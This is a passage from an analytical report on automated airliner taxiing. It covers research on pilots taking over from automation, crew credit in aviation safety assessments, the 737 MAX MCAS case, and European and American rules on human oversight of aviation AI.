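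Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in this experiment kept working throughout and could help the crew deal with the fault, which was a failed valve in the plant. They add that eight crews in each group may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. The first objection is convincing for taxiing, because a crew that has a working taxi system when a tyre bursts is much better off than one whose taxi system has just lost the aircraft's position. So the effect is fairly well established for students at computers but remains an open question for professionals.

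A taxiing crew can also stop, look at the chart and ask the controller where it is, which participants in these experiments could not do. Poor awareness on the ground should therefore usually cause only a few minutes' delay. On or near a runway, however, the crew has to know its position at once to decide whether to stop.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a quick physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as the bang of a lightning strike. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues write in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method* that surprise lasts longer than startle. Either can occur without the other. A taxi system that quietly takes the wrong turn would surprise a crew without startling it, while unexpected hard braking would probably do both.

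*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) is the best controlled test of surprise in airline pilots. Twenty pilots, averaging about 7,000 flight hours, practised recovering from stalls and unusual attitudes in a moving simulator. Each then met the same stall twice. A strong tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose upward. In one run, the pilots knew a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and that they were now judging illusions of movement. Just before the stall, the experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise run first.

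The experimenters checked four parts of the standard recovery procedure.

| Step | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic thrust before making large control inputs | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down first | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
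| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer of the criteria, and none met more. The average time from the start of the tailwind to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. These times happen to be close to the response times implied by the FAA's autopilot guidance, which are two seconds for an approach and four for cruise. Part of the delay came from looking away, but a taxiing pilot reading a checklist would also be looking away.

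However, all 20 pilots recovered from the stall, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 feet when they expected the stall. They had only a short practice session beforehand, and many made mistakes even without the surprise. Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might be resistant to surprise.

The lesson for taxiing depends on the failure. Stall recovery has several steps, and the most important one, pushing the nose down, can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling. Stopping an aircraft takes one familiar movement that a startled person tends to make anyway, so a crew that misses a hold-short line might do quite well once it reacts. But a taxiing airliner may be only a few metres from the grass, which leaves far less room for a clumsy response than the thousands of feet below the stalling aircraft.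 Braking can also be the wrong response, as in a fast drift or halfway across a runway.

Training can help to some extent. Montague describes a later simulator experiment by Landman in which training was more effective when pilots practised in varied, unpredictable scenarios than when they practised the same responses in a fixed order. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, worked with the airline KLM on a simple technique for pilots to use when startled or surprised, and included it in an ordinary recurrent training session for forty KLM pilots. A technique that begins with a pause to collect one's thoughts suits a taxiway well if the pilot has stopped the aircraft first, but it would take longer than the 1.7 seconds available before a missed line at 10 knots.

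Surprise is hard to reproduce in automation research. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which every automated trial included a silent failure, with a motorcycle crossing the car's path. The experimenters also told participants that the automation might make detection errors that led to collisions. This is a sensible way to collect many takeovers from each person, but after the first one or two a driver has good reason to expect the next. A test of automated taxiing would need something closer to Landman's deception, and could probably surprise each crew only once.

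### Which skills fade

Pilots who stop doing a task lose some of the skills it requires faster than others. In 1971, researchers retested trained pilots after four months without flying. The pilots had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but they had become worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same split in pilots who flew constantly but left much of the work to automation. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. This group closely resembles the one that missed a quarter of its altitude callouts. The two studies may have used the same pilots, so their results might not be independent.

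Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which shows pilots what control inputs to make. The group still flew reasonably well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15% of cases without either aid and 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not significant.

Navigation was much worse. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and draws it on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. None of them had practised this recently. They could still tune the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have broken off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without an error. Pilots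 whose minds had wandered more made more of these errors.

The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that would normally identify them. Nearly all of the pilots noticed the faults, so the results bear directly on the fourth premise. All 16 commented on the faulty altimeter, but five never checked it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, all 16 commented on it and 15 looked at other instruments, but 15 then slowed until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instruments in training did no better.

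This was a hard test because the airspeed fault left no correct reading anywhere in the cockpit, and the other pilot was working for the experimenters and offered no advice. A normal crew of two would probably have done better, but the result is still good evidence that noticing a problem and solving it are separate abilities.

If taxiing follows the same pattern, a captain who has let the system taxi for five years will still be able to keep the nosewheel on the line, but will be less familiar with the layout of large airports and less in the habit of working out the next turn before reaching it. A crew needs that knowledge and that habit when the system disengages at an unfamiliar intersection. A crew that stopped could ask for progressive instructions, but a pilot who was unsure of the aircraft's position and kept going might turn onto a runway.

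According to Casner and colleagues, hand skills last if the pilot learned them thoroughly. A pilot who joined an airline after automated taxiing became normal might never learn to taxi that well. An airline could prevent this by requiring new pilots to taxi by hand for their first few hundred flights, and could keep navigation skills fresh on a desktop simulator. It could also ask pilots to follow the route actively while the system taxis, although the researchers were unsure whether people can get much better at this.

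### Air France 447

The best-known failed takeover happened on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. The captain had left the cockpit and two co-pilots were at the controls when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected without warning and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling.

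AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French accident investigation authority, the BEA, as finding that "inappropriate control inputs" destabilised the flight path after the autopilot disconnected. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and realised late that the aircraft had left its flight path. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

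The aircraft was flyable when the crew took over, and they had minutes rather than seconds. This takeover would have passed a safety case that covered only whether the pilots could take control and had time to do so. The accident also shows that automation tends to hand over when conditions are bad. A taxi system is most likely to hand over in heavy snow, in fog or where the paint has worn away. Pilots also have the most trouble seeing where they are in those conditions, so the taxis they take over would be unusually difficult.

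The Flight 447 accident is a poor guide to how crews would act after taking over on the ground, because the co-pilots could not stop, had no view outside to correct their misunderstanding, and were flying at high altitude, where an aircraft tolerates less rough handling. The ground equivalent would be a crew that kept moving while it tried to understand a confusing display. A clear rule to stop first and diagnose the problem afterwards would prevent most such cases.

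### Two pilots, one aircraft

On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 from New York was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in cloud. The crew had switched off the autopilot at 1,670 feet, and the co-pilot was flying by hand. He was surprised to find the aircraft banked and broke off the approach. The bank was only 6 degrees, and the aircraft was very close to the correct approach path. FlightGlobal reported that investigators found no fault in the flight controls and that the aircraft had been responding to the co-pilot's own inputs.

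According to BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*, the co-pilot pulled the nose up quickly. This surprised the captain, who had been monitoring, and he pushed it down. Both pilots then made inputs at the same time for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they pushed and pulled against each other hard enough to separate the two control columns, which normally move together. When the columns are separated, the aircraft follows the average of their positions. The crew regained control and made another approach to a different runway.

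The incident shows how badly two competent pilots can coordinate when one intervenes in a hurry, but no automation failed, so it does not show what happens when an automated system hands over control. BEA's *Dual inputs* describes two similar events on ATR 72 turboprops. Near Sydney in 2014, the captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot, and their opposing inputs overstressed the aircraft and damaged its tail. In French Polynesia in 2022, both pilots kept moving the controls even after the captain announced he was taking over. In all three cases, the captain was the monitoring pilot and intervened by instinct.

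Such conflicts are rare, and most are harmless. BEA reports that in 2022 Air France recorded simultaneous inputs on about 4 in every 10,000 Boeing 777 flights, usually a brief touch by the monitoring pilot during take-off or landing. A search of five years of the airline's 777 and 787 data found no other case in which the controls separated.

Automated taxiing could make conflicting inputs from the two pilots more common. When one pilot is steering, it is fairly clear who should act first, but when the system is steering, both pilots are monitoring and may reach for the controls at the same moment. Stopping is fairly safe from conflict, because one pilot's braking still works if the other leaves the pedals alone. Conflict is more likely in steering, where one pilot may turn the tiller while the other presses a rudder pedal the opposite way. One may also add thrust to clear a runway while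 the other brakes. The airline would have to decide in advance which pilot takes over, and the flight deck should warn the crew when both are making inputs, as Airbus aircraft already do in flight.

### Where crews intervene well

Accident and serious incident reports overrepresent takeovers that go wrong, because investigators seldom examine a crew that handles a problem well. A joint FAA and industry working group reported in 2013 that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights. Landman and colleagues note that automation seems to surprise pilots quite often, usually without consequences. If crews generally made matters worse when they intervened, airline flying would be far more dangerous than it is.

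This is strong evidence that pilots are good at managing failures in general, but weaker evidence that they do well when they have to take over within seconds. Most malfunctions are minor, come with a warning and a checklist, and give the crew several minutes to respond. The rejected take-off is a closer comparison, because the crew has to act almost at once, on the ground, in a heavy aircraft.

Before each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed called V1. The aircraft can still stop on the runway up to V1, but after that the crew normally continues even if an engine fails. At low speed a captain will reject the take-off for almost any warning. Above about 80 or 100 knots, depending on the airline, the captain will do so only for a few serious problems, such as a fire, an engine failure or a doubt that the aircraft can fly. The crew briefs these rules beforehand and practises them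 regularly in the simulator. At many airlines the captain keeps a hand on the thrust levers until V1, ready to close them and brake. American certification rules also allow for human delay by adding the distance covered in two seconds at V1 to the stopping distance.

Crews occasionally mishandle rejected take-offs, and some have run off the end of a runway after rejecting too late. But the procedure shows that people can intervene reliably within seconds when most of the decision has been worked out in advance. Automated taxiing currently has few of the procedure's features.

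| | Rejected take-off | Taking over an automated taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to intervene | A short list that depends on speed | Many, depending on the route, the traffic and the clearance |
| Last moment to act | V1, calculated beforehand and called out | Changes all along the route, and nobody calls it out |
| Correct action | Stop | Usually stop, but sometimes steer or keep moving |
| Length of the watch | Less than a minute | About 20 minutes on average |
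| Preparation | Briefed before each take-off and practised in the simulator | No established drill |
| Knowledge of position | The crew has just lined up on the runway | The crew may have to work it out |

*Le système de décollage automatique d’Embraer obtient la certification de l’ANAC* (Dagouret, 2026) reported on 3 December that Brazil's aviation authority had certified Embraer's automatic take-off system. The E195-E2 will be the first airliner to have it. The software controls the rotation, when the nose comes up and the aircraft lifts off, and the first part of the climb. Embraer says the system makes take-offs more consistent, reduces the crew's workload, and lets aircraft use shorter runways or carry more from them.

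Embraer's announcement doesn't cover what the crew has to monitor or how it rejects a take-off with the system engaged. V1 always comes at or before rotation, so the crew has to decide whether to reject before the software performs its manoeuvre. Until then, the crew presumably still has to watch the engines, the speed and the aircraft's path along the runway. It would make sense for the captain to reject as they do today, by closing the thrust levers, with the software disengaging in response. A different action for automatic take-offs would make existing training much less useful.

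After V1, rejecting the takeoff is usually unsafe, and the pilot's remaining override is to fly the rotation by hand. If the software raised the nose too early or too far, the tail could hit the runway within a second or two. The pilot would have little time, but would only have to compare one pitch angle with a known target, at a moment when both pilots are paying close attention. A taxiing pilot, by contrast, has to compare a whole route with a remembered clearance, perhaps 15 minutes into an uneventful taxi.

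Airlines could apply to taxiing more of the preparation that helps crews reject a take-off well. Before an automated taxi, the crew could brief each runway on the route and agree which pilot will take over. That pilot could rest a foot near the brakes on the way to each hold-short line. The crew could also agree that their default response will be to stop first on a taxiway, but to keep moving on a runway until the aircraft is clear of it, unless something is in the way.

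Taxiing has no equivalent of V1, but the display could supply one. For each hold-short line, software can calculate the last point at which hard braking would still stop the aircraft in time, and mark it on the map. A pilot who saw the aircraft approaching that point without slowing would have a clear reason and deadline for braking. The crew would still have to catch a misheard clearance from memory.

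## How safety assessments count on the crew

Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to decide how far to count on the pilots. In a safety assessment, engineers list what could fail, work out how each failure would affect the aircraft, and show that the worst failures are rare enough. The effect often depends on whether somebody catches the failure. If a taxi system steers towards the grass, the aircraft may be damaged unless a pilot brakes in time, in which case there may only be a short delay. The engineers therefore have to make an assumption about whether crews will notice failures and respond well, and that assumption affects how thoroughly the manufacturer must prove the system.

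### From hazard class to evidence

The main rule is section 25.1309 in the United States and CS 25.1309 in Europe. Under both, engineers classify failures by their effect, and failures with worse effects must be rarer. The FAA called this a "logical and acceptable inverse relationship" in its 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*.

| Class | Effect, in short | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
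|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

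The last column gives the development assurance level, which is how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will wear out, but not how often a design mistake will make a program go wrong. Regulators therefore require a stricter development process, with more testing and more independent checking, for functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

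Failures are classed partly by what the crew can handle. According to Bentley's (2024) guide to EASA's terms, a minor failure involves only crew actions "well within their capabilities". In a hazardous failure, the workload may be so high that the pilots cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately.

A manufacturer may also take credit for crew action, which means assuming in the analysis that the pilots will respond correctly. Under EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309, the manufacturer has to verify that the system indicates the failure to the crew, that the crew will recognise it, and that the crew has a reasonable prospect of acting successfully and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists usually judge this together, and in complex cases they may need simulator or flight tests to confirm it. If they are satisfied, the analyst may treat the probability of correct crew action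 as one.

EASA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, which is understandable because error rates vary so much with the task. As a result, once specialists have approved relying on the crew to catch a type of failure, the calculation assumes the crew will catch every one, even if it would actually catch only nine out of ten.

Suppose a taxi system fails to detect a fuel truck. If the assessors assume that nobody will brake, they might class the failure as hazardous, and the function that detects obstacles would need level B. If they accept that a pilot will see the truck and stop, they might class it as minor, and level D would be enough.

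### One sign reader, three assurance levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) worked through a real example of this in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their software uses a neural network to find and read airport signs in pictures from a camera on the front of the aircraft. They considered three uses for it.

The network could misread the same sign in all three uses, but the software needs a different level in each. In the first, the software shows the pilots which signs it has found. The team judged that a failure would have only minor effects and assigned level D. In the second, the software warns the crew or brakes automatically in a dangerous situation, such as passing a holding position sign without the controller's approval, and it needs level C. In the third, the software sends the signs it finds to a system that taxis the aircraft with full autonomy, and it needs level B or A, depending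 on the category of aircraft.

The justification for level D is that the pilot "is still responsible for the continuous perception of the visual environment" and keeps full control. This argument is sound for a pilot who steers by hand, because steering requires looking outside. A pilot who monitors an automated taxi system has the same duty, but the task no longer forces them to look outside. An assessor who applied the argument to automated taxiing would be assuming that the pilot is paying attention because the pilot is responsible for doing so.

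Boeing's design falls between the second and third uses because the system steers by itself, as in the third, but a crew monitors it. How much the safety assessment relies on that crew could therefore determine whether the software that reads signs and markings needs level C, B or A.

Moving up even one level took considerable work. The team had used a single network for level D, but for level C they added a second network and a safety monitor that compares the two. The monitor passes on a result only if both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. To keep the networks from sharing mistakes, the team required them to differ in architecture, programming language and hardware, learn from separate sets of images, and come from different developers.

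In return, each network could stay at level D while the pair together counted as level C. Dmitriev and colleagues checked their work against 23 objectives for level C. They met 14 directly, covered another four by testing the network instead of the final program, and justified the remaining five by pointing to the second network and the monitor. Those five include tracing the software's behaviour back to its requirements and showing that tests have covered all of it. Nobody knows how to do either for a neural network using the usual methods.

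This is a useful case study, but it would not be enough to justify putting the software on an airliner. All the images came from flight simulators, and a data table lists only 48 out of 552 as showing snow. The second network achieved 100% precision on its test images, meaning that everything it reported as a sign was one. Precision does not count missed signs, which are the dangerous error before a runway. If both networks missed the same sign, the monitor would not catch the error, because it works by detecting disagreement between them.

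### Whether the reasoning is circular

Crew credit can look circular. The aircraft needs a crew to watch the system because the system is imperfect. Because a crew is watching, the manufacturer may prove the system less thoroughly. This allows the system to be more imperfect, which makes the crew more necessary.

Depending on two imperfect safeguards is normal in engineering, however. An airliner has two engines because either may fail, and having two means that neither has to be perfect. This reasoning is sound as long as somebody has checked each engine separately and the two do not usually fail together. The same two conditions apply to the crew and the automated taxi system when a safety assessment credits the crew as a safeguard.

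The table of classes gives an idea of how good the crew would have to be. Let f be the rate at which the system fails and m the share of failures that the crew misses. Suppose the failure is hazardous if the crew misses it and major if the crew catches it. Then two limits apply:

f ≤ 10⁻⁵ and f × m ≤ 10⁻⁷

If a system fails as often as the first limit allows, it meets the second only if m is at most 0.01, so the crew can miss no more than one failure in 100. If a missed failure would be catastrophic, the crew can miss no more than one in 10,000. These figures are rough because assurance levels describe how carefully engineers developed the software, not how often it fails. Still, one in 100 is demanding, given that the 747 pilots in Casner and Schooler's simulator missed a quarter of their altitude callouts.

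When the analyst treats correct crew action as certain, m becomes zero and the second limit disappears from the calculation. The assessment then depends entirely on the specialists' judgement that the crew will notice and act. The argument is circular if they expect the crew to notice mainly because the procedures tell it to monitor. They avoid this problem if they have tested their judgement with realistic crews.

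Independence between the pilot and the taxi system is harder to establish. Dmitriev and colleagues needed a list of requirements to make two networks independent enough to count as a pair. Assessors have no similar list for a pilot and a taxi system, although the two influence each other. Parasuraman's experiments showed that people check a system less when it is consistently reliable. A pilot may also check the system against a display that the system itself produces. EASA made a similar distinction in its September 2026 paper, though for the AI tools that aviation companies use in their work. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. By this standard, a pilot provides some independent verification by comparing the next turn with a remembered clearance, but very little by glancing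 at the system's own route.

If assessors apply them strictly, EASA's conditions for crew credit should also prevent this circular reasoning in many cases. When the system fails to brake for a hold-short line at 10 knots, the crew has about 1.7 seconds to respond, so no assessor should accept that they will act in time. When the system's speech recognition gets a clearance wrong, the crew may have plenty of time but no indication of the error. Credit seems reasonable for failures such as drifting slowly on a wide taxiway or not detecting a truck in plain view.

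The worst credible effect of a failure sets the function's level. If one failure of the steering or the route planning could put the aircraft in front of a landing airliner before the crew could prevent it, that function would need level A or B, no matter how many other failures the crew would catch. Strict assessors would then give the crew's monitoring little influence on the level. The circularity is mainly a danger where assessors treat crew monitoring as a single answer to every failure.

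### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The best-known failure of such an assumption involved the Boeing 737 MAX, even though Boeing had tested the assumption. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the nose behaved when the wings met the air at a steep angle. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS detected a steep angle, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

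In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the MCAS software. Boeing had classed unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as a major hazard in normal flight. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the control column, and use the trim switches to relieve the force. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would switch off the electric trim, following a procedure they were supposed to know by heart.

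Boeing assumed that pilots would do the first part of this within about four seconds, which matches the FAA's autopilot guidance for cruise. A U.S. House committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

The class also influenced the design, because a single fault is allowed to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wings to the air. Confidence in the pilots therefore helped justify leaving out a second sensor that could have exposed a false reading.

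To check its assumptions, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and watched the nose drop. But Boeing produced the movement directly, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause it. According to Air101 (2019), Dana Schulze of the NTSB told reporters that the tests "did not look at all potential flight deck alerts and indications" that such a fault would set off.

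On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading as the aircraft left Jakarta. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight, warning of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the MCAS software pushed the nose down. Each time the captain trimmed it back up, the software pushed it down again a few seconds later, more than 20 times in all. The crew was also talking to controllers and searching for the right checklist before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

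The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information when a similar fault occurred on 10 March 2019, because Boeing and the FAA had by then told airlines which procedure to use. They switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand against the load on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes in *A Gap*.

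Boeing was right that a crew could save the aircraft. The day before the Lion Air accident, different pilots flew the same aircraft with the same kind of fault. After several activations, they switched off the electric trim and continued to Jakarta. They had a third pilot in the cockpit with them. Boeing's safety assessment, however, depended on nearly every crew being able to save the aircraft.

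NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would" and added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

A manufacturer could easily repeat the weakness in Boeing's test with a taxi system. Suppose it tests whether pilots can handle a nosewheel that suddenly swings to one side, and the simulator reproduces only the swing. In service, a faulty sensor might cause the swing and also produce a steering warning, a brake warning and a wrong position on the map. The pilots would then have to make sense of four symptoms at once instead of the single one in the test.

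### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. One was to have Boeing redo the safety assessments in which it had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering the effect of every alert "on pilot recognition and response" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB wanted the same review for other airliners, and it wanted the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating such assumptions and then add them to its rules and guidance.

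Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, when a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner design, its safety assessment must consider "realistic pilot response times" to failures, and the FAA must receive the data and assumptions behind it. The act also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first. Two years later, Congress exempted the 737 MAX versions still awaiting certification from the alerting requirement, but required Boeing to add other safety features to the MAX.

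The FAA had already required changes to the MAX itself. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each steep-angle event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators from four jurisdictions had airline crews of varied experience try the new procedures and training in a simulator. Trials like these come closer to the evidence an automated taxi system needs than a session with the manufacturer's own test pilots does.

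Changes to the general method have been slower. In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), to standardise how manufacturers assess systems on large airliners, including flight controls. Much of it concerns equipment faults that stay hidden until a second fault occurs. The agency published matching guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), three days later. In December an industry working group sent the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a report on predicting, during design, the errors crews might make.

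A year after the new rule, the FAA still listed the underlying problem among its challenges. It wrote in *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) that traditional methods of assessing failures "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance". It also said that the manufacturer is responsible for designing a system that is safe with the pilot behaviour that can be expected. This principle is sensible, and it shifts the emphasis away from assuming that pilots will respond correctly. But the framework sets out principles and does not tell an applicant how to measure what pilots will do.

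### What regulators now ask about the human role

The most concrete requirement, CS 25.1302, predates the AI rules and applies to any equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform their tasks with the equipment. Any behaviour that matters to the operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". As far as practicable, the equipment must also let the crew manage the errors that people can be expected to make in good faith when using it. The FAA has a matching rule.

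The duty to allow appropriate intervention requires more of a taxi system than a disconnect button, because disconnecting in the middle of a turn could leave nobody steering. The duty to make errors manageable would apply when a pilot confirms the wrong route, or presses a disconnect button thinking it also stops the aircraft.

A manufacturer can show compliance with CS 25.1302 in several ways, including comparison with an already approved design, analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests. EASA expects more thorough evidence for equipment that is new or complex. An automated taxi system is both, so approving one without testing it with crews in a simulator would be hard to justify. The rule does not specify how many crews must take part or what share of failures they must catch.

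In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, which would include Boeing's system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA said the design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and "can safely intervene when necessary". It also said it would at first limit how critical an AI system's functions may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

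The limit on criticality is cautious, but it could give manufacturers a reason to count more on the crew in their safety assessments. If the limit were level C, for example, a company whose taxi system would need level B if the assessment didn't count on the crew could get it approved only by arguing that the pilots make its failures less severe. EASA would have to examine that argument especially closely.

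The proposal does not yet impose duties on airliner manufacturers. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against giving AI even limited authority over operations. This position would rule out the automatic readback in Boeing's design, but it would not by itself make pilots better at monitoring.

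EASA published its proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify under this proposal for an assurance level one step lower than normal. A governance board at EASA would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

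There is a good case for accepting a lower level when an automated system is safer than taxiing by hand. If automated taxiing prevented many runway incursions, demanding so much proof that nobody could afford to build it would lead to more deaths. But a manufacturer might count the crew twice. A function that needed level B could drop to C because the pilots will catch its failures, and then to D because the system is safer than taxiing by hand, a comparison that already assumes the same pilots are watching. EASA could prevent this by allowing only one of the two reductions for any function.

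Issue 03 also describes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. This resembles the run-time monitors Collins Aerospace demonstrated. It would make the safety argument easier to check, because engineers can test a software monitor against millions of simulated failures, and its performance does not decline over long periods of monitoring as a person's can.

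Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most explicit about the human role. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on it too much. They must be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A stop command would usually meet that last requirement on a taxiway, but perhaps not on an active runway.

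Article 14 applies to airliners only indirectly, however. Article 108 of the same act amends the EU's main aviation law, so that when the European Commission makes rules on AI in safety components of aircraft, it must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. A manufacturer would therefore have to comply with the resulting aviation rules, and nobody could ground its taxi system simply for breaching Article 14. The article also imposes a duty about design, and although it mentions automation bias, a provider does not have to show by experiment that overseers resist it.

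EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference suggests that authorities ask applicants whether "the expected human role [is] realistic in normal and abnormal operations". An experiment with crews would answer that question best, but it would need a lot of them. If none of n crews misses a failure, we can rule out with 95% confidence only miss rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. Even if 20 crews all caught the failure, a miss rate of up to 14% would remain possible at that confidence level. Supporting the figure of one in 100 would take about 300 crews without a miss, and each crew could be surprised perhaps only once.

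Manufacturers are unlikely to test 300 crews on every failure, so most applicants should claim a success rate much lower than 99% for the pilots. A test of 20 or 30 ordinary airline crews could still reveal a badly mistaken assumption, if the failure occurred in the middle of a dull taxi and came with all the alerts it would really cause. If nine pilots missed it, that would be enough to show that the safety assessment should give the crew little credit.

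The FAA's framework calls automation "supervised" if a pilot must monitor it, and "alternative" if it can operate without supervision, although a pilot can still do the task instead. A manufacturer that could not show that monitoring works could aim for the second category and prove the system safe without relying on monitoring. That would cost more at the start, but the pilots' monitoring would then be an extra protection that the safety assessment did not need.

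## What the law makes the pilot responsible for

The law may hold a pilot responsible for a failure even when the crew has little chance of catching it. The consequences for the pilot depend on what "responsible" means. It can mean that the pilot holds command, with authority over the aircraft and a duty to operate it safely. It can also mean that the aviation authority may suspend or revoke the pilot's licence, that the pilot owes damages to injured people, or that a prosecutor may bring charges.

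A pilot can bear one kind of legal responsibility without the others. Suppose an airliner rolls over a hold-short line and stops without hitting anything. The captain was in command throughout and may have to answer to the aviation authority. But the captain owes no damages, because no one was harmed, and will almost certainly not face criminal charges.

A monitoring pilot's legal duties come from the general rules on command, not from the duties that EASA's document gives to pilots. EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, and accepts no liability for its accuracy.

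### What command includes

The basic American rule, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives the pilot "final authority" over how it is operated (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). It also allows the pilot to break other operating rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, and the FAA can then ask for a written report.

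Section 121.533, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also puts airline captains in command "during flight time" and makes them responsible for the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aircraft. The FAA defines flight time as starting when an aircraft moves under its own power for the purpose of flight, so it includes taxiing. The rule gives the captain full authority over the other crew members. It dates from 1964 and does not mention automation.

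Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which sets out ICAO's international rules of the air, makes the pilot in command responsible for following those rules "whether manipulating the controls or not" and gives that pilot final authority over the aircraft. The drafters were probably thinking of a captain who lets the co-pilot fly, but the wording also fits a captain who lets software taxi the aircraft. The European Union has copied this rule into its own law almost word for word.

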